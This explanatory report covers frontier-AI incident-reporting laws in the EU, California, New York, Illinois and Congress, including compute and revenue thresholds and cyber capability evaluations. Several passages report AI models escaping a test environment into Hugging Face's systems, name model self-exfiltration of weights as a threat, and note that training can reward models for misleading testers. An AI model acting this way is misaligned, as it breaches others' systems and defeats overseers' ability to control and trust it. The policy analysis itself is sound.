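# Mandatory Incident Disclosure for Frontier AI Cyber Risk: Thresholds, Audits and Reporting Duties in the EU and the US

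## What threshold-triggered incident disclosure is, and which laws require it

Threshold-triggered incident disclosure is a legal duty on developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents involving those models to a public authority. It binds only developers above a certain size, which legislators usually measure by the computing power used to train a model, and it covers only events that fit a legal description of severe harm or severe danger. The European Union and California have such a duty in force. New York and Illinois will have one from 1 January 2027, and members of the US Congress have proposed a federal version.

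The US texts define frontier models as general-purpose systems, like those that power ChatGPT or Claude, whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. EU law sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Both cover cyber risk along with other dangers, including biological weapons and loss of human control over a model.

### What cyber risk from a frontier model covers

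A model can attack computer systems on its own. Developers now connect models to tools and give them long tasks with little supervision, and a model working this way may find and exploit a weakness in someone's network without being told to. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A person can also use a model's skill and speed to carry out an attack, e.g., by having it search a bank's software for flaws and write the code that exploits them.

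Theft of the model itself is a separate danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how an input becomes an output. A frontier model has an enormous number of weights, which together hold nearly everything it has learned. Weights are data, so a thief can copy them, and nobody can recall the stolen copy. Many of a developer's safeguards, such as account checks, filters and staff who watch for abuse, are separate from the weights. Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines avoids those safeguards and can retrain the model to remove any refusals the developer trained into it.

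Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, point out that the EU's code of practice counts "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights outside the developer's control, among the insider threats that companies must defend against. Their summary also shows that the laws cover cyber dangers unevenly. California's list of risks mentions autonomous cyberattacks, while the EU code covers cyber offence in general, so a criminal's use of a model as a tool is more clearly covered by the EU text. The federal bill has language for all three cases.

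### Why governments want reports, and why only some

The developer of a frontier model knows far more about it than anyone else. Its staff run the tests and hold the logs, and they often use a model internally before announcing it. Outsiders depend largely on what the company chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry.

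The California Report on Frontier AI Policy is the closest thing the American state laws have to an intellectual origin. Governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts to prepare it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more contested California bill on frontier AI. The report was published in June 2025 and is based on the principle of "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so governments need a system for reporting adverse events once models are in use. They think existing regulators could act on much of what is reported without new AI-specific powers. They add that thresholds are imperfect but necessary for deciding whom a rule covers, and that legislators should provide for changing them.

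The California Report on Frontier AI Policy endorsed no bill, but SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, contains much of what the report recommended: published safety information, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and a threshold for coverage. The law fits a wider shift described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), in which state legislators put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency, partly in response to the dispute over SB 1047. The report proposed monitoring the effects of AI in general use, but SB 53 requires reports of only a few types of severe incident.

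In Congress, the argument has been more about speed. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who introduced a separate incident-reporting bill in June 2026, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it would give the government the information it needs to act quickly when a high-capability system fails. Responding to incidents and learning from them call for different reports. An authority needs a few facts immediately to contain an attack, but a fuller account some weeks later is more useful for understanding the cause.

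One reason not to require companies to report everything is volume. People constantly try to misuse popular models, and most attempts come to nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes this argument most fully. It warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the ones they could act on, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes the data hard to compare. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its preference for narrow duties is unsurprising. Its point about volume is still valid, at least for an authority with a small staff.

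Another reason to limit reporting is the burden on companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended its focus on a few very large companies by saying that smaller ones should spend their time building technology rather than on federal paperwork, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Secrecy is a further reason. A useful incident report explains how a safeguard failed or how an intruder reached the weights, and that information could also help the next intruder. The federal bill would therefore restrict access to officials with a specific need to know. Every extra report adds to the sensitive material that the authority has to protect.

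### From coverage threshold to follow-up

Incident disclosure is one step in a longer process. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act includes every step, so it is a good example, although it is not law.

A company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is over the coverage threshold, the limit used to decide which developers and models a law applies to. If its revenue and AI spending are also high enough, it must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In the US texts, catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In the framework, the company must identify capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, such as being able to carry out a cyberattack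 unaided. The company tests the model against those levels, then decides whether to release it and whether to use it internally.

An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its own framework. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough.

If the model gets into another firm's network during an internal test and does damage there, the developer's staff would have to compare the event with the reporting trigger, the legal description of what a developer has to report. If it matches, the developer would send a confidential report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it arose from internal use. The Under Secretary would have to review the report, and state attorneys general who had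 opted in would also receive it. Congress would get an anonymised, aggregated account each year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

A reportable event remains reportable even if the developer had earlier judged the model safe or an auditor had found nothing wrong. But the early links affect whether anybody notices the event. Under the FRONTIER Act text, a framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, the bill's term for reportable events. An auditor who checks compliance with the framework therefore also checks how the company detects incidents. A developer that keeps poor records of what its models do in-house may have little to report, even if serious events occurred.

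Follow-up is arguably the weakest part of any such scheme, because it is easier for a statute to require reports than to create a recipient competent to act on them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a reporting mandate should not be treated as a substitute for the capacity to respond, and recommends that institutions build up staff and procedures in step with the reports they expect. The EU code makes the developer responsible for part of this work by requiring its final report to analyse root causes and set out corrective measures.

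Not all existing laws include every element of threshold-triggered disclosure. California, for instance, does not require an annual outside audit. The EU code relies on independent evaluators to test new models, except those that are similarly safe to earlier models or safer.

### How incident reports differ from other disclosures

Frontier developers already publish a good deal about their models, and the same laws require some of it. The federal bill would require a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it released a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report would include the model's release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. This report is public and written before anything has gone wrong, whereas an incident report goes to an authority in confidence after an incident and may concern a model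 the public has never heard of.

Summaries of risk assessments fall between the two. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same at the federal level. Like transparency reports, these summaries are filed on a schedule, but they go to the authority rather than the public. They could give officials some warning of a danger before it becomes an incident.

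Voluntary information sharing does not depend on a particular event occurring first. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to exchange information with one another about vulnerabilities in their models, threats against them and capabilities of concern, including offensive cyber capabilities. The Forum would leave near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) largely to such channels. It also cautions that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can itself trigger a duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum supports it with reasoning rather than data. The Forum also says the first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements, but gives no examples.

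Governments cannot rely on such an exchange for oversight. The agreement began as a pilot among the companies, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it might appropriately share with governments.

### The laws and bills as of December 2026

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, while Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories are expected to comply from August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement starts in August 2026.

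California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Under it, developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in late 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act closely resembles the California law but requires faster reporting and more detailed frameworks.

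Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out its requirement of an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states has. Reports will go to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. Incident reporting appears to start on the earlier date, so Illinois would receive reports for a year before the Act requires audits of developers' frameworks.

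Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, whereas Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both are partly right, because the basic duty is much the same in each state, but companies will still have to track different recipients, dates and audit rules.

There is no federal statute of this kind yet. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. The draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes. The narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, came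 out of the same project, and three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day.

The Hugging Face breach changed the politics around the bill. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that by late August one sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee session and new language on containing models. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. Two changes from the original matter politically. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, and the bill now leaves stronger state laws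 in place, whereas the July text would have pre-empted state rules on incident reporting.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare it with two rival proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and judge the SAFE draft the strongest of the three. None of them has passed, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

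| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | In force; signatories expected to comply since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | European AI Office |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | California Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State |
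| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | US Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026; revised version announced in November | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, under the July text |

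## Which developers and models are covered: compute, revenue and spending thresholds

All of these laws start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU sets a compute threshold and also lets officials add other models. The American laws also use a covered developer's revenue to decide how much it has to do, and the FRONTIER Act would add the developer's spending on AI as a criterion.

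### The EU presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Benchmarks and other technical tools can also establish them, so a model below that figure can still qualify.

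The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the test, or after it becomes clear that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. Good safeguards or a small number of users would presumably not be enough. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

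The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission must keep a public list of the models in the class.

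The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes the Commission's rule for companies that modify a model someone else trained. Such a company becomes a provider in its own right if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the original has systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

### The three state laws

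The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, and compute the developer still intends to use counts toward the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

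Every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents. It must also publish a basic transparency report with each new model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write and follow a frontier AI framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

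SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalty clause covers only large ones. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law without facing that fine.

New York's law now uses the same definitions as California's. The original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The weakness of a cost test is that a model can drop out of the law simply because chips get cheaper. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue test for large developers. Like California's law, the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires all frontier developers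 to report incidents but penalizes only large ones for failing to.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. This exclusion is important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

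The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same 10²⁶ and $500 million figures, and it too requires all covered developers to report incidents but penalizes only large ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds "materially identical" to those of the other two states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Few major developers could therefore avoid all three by locating elsewhere.

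### The federal bill's spending test

The July text of the FRONTIER Act published by the U.S. House of Representatives has the same compute threshold but three tiers of developers. Any frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

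The bill defines spending broadly to include money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. On the first day of each month, a developer would check whether it is covered. In the states, by contrast, a company whose sales jump in the spring does not count as large until the following January.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Test for heavier duties | Duties of every covered developer | Further duties of larger developers |
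|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵, plus designation | None | Serious incident reports and the other systemic-risk duties | None |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Incident reports, basic transparency reports | Framework, risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement |
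| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | Same as California | Same as California | Same as New York, plus an annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Above 10²⁶ | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Incident reports, transparency reports | Framework, risk summaries, annual audit, registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Above 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Incident reports, transparency reports | Large-tier duties, plus an adequacy assessment |

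### A worked example

Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters, all used for every token, on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is well over the EU's threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission, but it is only about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. To reach California's threshold in a single run, the same model would need about 42 trillion tokens.

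Now suppose the company improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, using another 7 × 10²⁵ operations. California counts both stages, which total 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model is now a frontier model and the company a frontier developer. If the company had planned the second stage from the beginning, California's law would arguably have applied to it from the start of training, because the definition includes compute that a developer intends to use.

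The result is less certain if a different company carries out the second stage. In the EU, 7 × 10²⁵ is far more than a third of the original compute, so the second company becomes a provider with its own duties. California's definition of a developer depends on the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". The second company has itself used only 7 × 10²⁵, so it could argue that it is not a frontier developer even though the finished model is over the threshold. The first company could argue that it never trained a frontier model. The text allows both arguments, though a court might reject one or both.

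A model's size is also a poor guide to its legal status, because the formula counts only the parameters used for each token, and many large models use only a fraction of theirs. A model with a trillion parameters may therefore fall below a threshold that a smaller model exceeds.

### A developer with large spending and little revenue

Some AI laboratories raise billions from investors long before they sell anything. For example, a laboratory might spend $3 billion on AI over three years, earn $5 million a year and train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

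If the developer offers the model in the EU, it has every systemic-risk duty, because the EU has no revenue test. In the three states, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must report incidents but does not need a framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be in the lowest tier, with no framework, audit or registration duty. The bill treats a developer as large only if it meets both a spending test and a revenue test. This developer's spending is three times the minimum, but it has earned only $15 million in 36 months. Unlike the state laws, though, the bill would let the government seek penalties from any frontier developer that failed to report an incident.

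The laboratory would move up a tier once its revenue over three years passed $50 million, while its annual revenue was still far below the states' $500 million threshold. The federal test therefore applies to heavily funded start-ups sooner, but it can also give a lower ranking to companies that the states treat as large. For example, a firm with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years is large in California but would be in the lowest federal tier.

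All four American texts add the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control) to a developer's own, so a small laboratory that a big technology company controls would count as large. They don't include the revenue of an investor that lacks control, even if it has invested billions.

The combination of tests is harder to defend for the largest developers, because revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance work but a poor measure of risk. A developer that had spent $12 billion and earned $4 billion would not have to hire a licensed organisation to judge its safeguards, although its models might be as dangerous as those of a higher-earning rival.

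### Why legislators chose compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives the EU's reasoning that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance. Nobody can test a model's hacking ability until the model exists, so a law based only on ability would leave a company unsure of its duties in the months when it most needs to prepare for them.

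A compute threshold also exempts most small firms without a separate rule, because few of them can pay for 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature stated in its findings that it aimed to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so a threshold at the frontier puts the duty on the developers most likely to face a new kind of incident.

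But according to the same findings, models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and new legislation may then be necessary. There is already some evidence that this is happening with cyber risk.

### Where compute is a poor guide to cyber danger

As training gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold creates two problems. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10²⁶ operations, so the law covers more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, so a future model could fall below the threshold even if it is as capable as one the law covers today. Raising the threshold would correct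 the first problem but make the second worse.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, makes the second problem worse. The small model gains much of the large one's skill at a fraction of the cost. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of such outputs would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines also treat smaller variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose. But that rule concerns a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations, and passing it does not create a duty to report incidents. The American texts do not mention distillation. They count later training toward an existing model's compute, but a distilled model is usually a new one.

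Even the largest companies might not have to report an incident in which one of their smaller models attacked someone's network, because the state laws require frontier developers to report only incidents involving their frontier models. California and Illinois encourage but do not require reports about smaller models.

Open-weight models raise a further problem, which *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) discusses in response to New York's law. The paper, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, cites a June 2026 study in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from one device to another. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models a few weeks later.

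The Toronto result shows that a serious cyber capability no longer depends on access to a frontier developer's servers. Because it was a demonstration by researchers, it does not measure how often criminals use such models or how much damage they do. Models that people can run on their own machines are generally far smaller than the ones these laws target, and their developers may have no reporting duty.

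A lower threshold would not solve this by itself. A company can see much of what users do with a model it runs on its own servers, but usually not what they do with a model whose weights it has published. The businesses that host the published model or build products on it have the logs, and New York's law does not cover them. Matias and Zhang conclude that reporting should extend along the whole supply chain. They also argue that compute thresholds cannot account for AI agents, systems that let a model take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. They think better criteria would include a system's autonomy, its tools and its deployment setting.

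Autonomy and access to tools do make a model dangerous in practice, but they can change from one day to the next, and the customer often changes them rather than the developer. A law based on those criteria would cover a very large number of businesses, many of which could not tell in advance whether it applied to them. A criminal who runs a worm on rented machines will not report it whatever the law requires, so in that case the useful reports would have to come from victims and hosting companies.

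Matias and Zhang also propose measures that would help at any threshold. They want common standards for describing incidents, since none exist, and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, because they think New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers do not yet have reliable ways to prevent this.

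### Uncertainty over who was covered in early 2026

Compute thresholds are hard for outsiders to apply because developers often do not publish their training compute, so it has to be estimated. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers nearly four weeks after the law took effect, and only OpenAI was publicly known to be a large one. Anthropic and Google were not on that list, although their models were among the most capable in the world and they may well have been covered.

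*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used third-party estimates to find that two well-known developers, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, were below California's threshold as of July 2026.

A developer can measure its compute in advance, but a regulator that receives no incident reports from a company cannot easily tell whether the company had no incidents or no duty to report them. This weakens the practical case for a compute threshold, though registration would help. Illinois will publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and the FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal list. Neither list would include the smaller frontier developers, which also have to report incidents and about which the public knows least.

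### Who can change the thresholds

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, and the laws differ in how they allow for that. The European Commission must amend the EU threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient, and it can raise or lower it. In the meantime, it can designate a single dangerous model without changing the threshold.

California leaves the decision to its legislature. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check. New York and Illinois will get recommendations through annual reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

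The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years to decide "whether an increase is warranted". The U.S. House of Representatives text also instructs the Under Secretary to set levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. These instructions do not fit together well, because better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do.

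If testers found in 2028 that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could break into a bank unaided, the Under Secretary could not extend the reporting duty to them. Congress would have to pass a new law, because the bill has no equivalent of the EU's designation power. A mistaken increase in the threshold might also be hard to undo, because the bill does not specify whether officials could return to the earlier figure.

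The one-way rule would assure companies below the threshold that no official could impose the duties on them by lowering the threshold, and investors in small firms would value that certainty. Officials may also need to raise the threshold to keep the number of covered developers manageable if the projection of more than 200 models by 2030 is about right. But long notice before any reduction would give small firms much of the same protection without a complete ban, and the bill already delays any change by at least 180 days.

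An increase in the federal threshold would put some pressure on California to raise its own, because the state's reviewers must align their recommendations with federal definitions where that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. A federal threshold that can only rise would be much less risky under the November revision, because states could then set their own reporting rules for the smaller models it leaves out.

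## How dangerous cyber capability is measured and what crossing a threshold sets off

Training compute determines whether a law covers a model, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do to a computer network. For that, legislators rely on developers, who define their own capability thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what happens when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, treat cyber capability quite differently from one another.

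### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described a High model as one that can either develop working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

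OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. The model can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved, or it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it. This makes sense because a model that can break into hardened networks unaided is dangerous as soon as it runs on the developer's own machines, and the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test.

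OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical for an upcoming model, Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

Some of the safeguards were in place by then. After the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August. For the release, it added monitoring that can stop a task. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared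 with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account checks outside the model would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. If a Claude model became able to attack hardened networks unaided, that alone would not trigger anything in the policy.

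Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic says the framework sets out a tiered system for evaluating models against this and other risks. Legislation therefore already affects what developers document, although developers still choose the tiers.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on regular reporting than on thresholds. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some internal ones. It publishes an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. Cyber capability does not trigger this extra analysis.

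Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to what the public cares about than a list of technical feats, but it is harder to test because someone has to estimate who would use the model and how much damage they would do. The company therefore also sets lower alert thresholds, so that test results give some warning before a model reaches the critical level.

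When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google DeepMind prepares a response plan and, before general release, reviews the case that the model is safe. It also aims to inform appropriate government authorities if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This is close to voluntary capability reporting, but the company decides whether a risk is unmitigated and material.

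### From capture-the-flag tasks to simulated networks

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks. A tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. OpenAI's models scored 27% on one set of these tasks in August 2025 and 76% in November. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks in April 2026. Before April 2025, no model had completed any of them.

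These tasks test one skill at a time, and AISI points out that a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. High scores are a reason to run harder tests but do not show that a model could take over a company's network.

Exploit benchmarks give a model a known vulnerability in real software and test whether it can write code that exploits it. Astra scored 100% on one of these, ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination). OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.

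Experts then gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's protections when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system. Such tests provide stronger evidence than any benchmark score because the model couldn't have memorised the answers. They also take far more expert time, so a developer can't repeat them for every version of a model.

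Testers use simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. But the network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had built an attack route into it.

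### The December 2026 results

AISI's next major test was Zero Energy, a range that took five months to design, build and secure. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether a model can find and exploit a path through a security-reviewed company network with no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

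| Model | Runs in which it took the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

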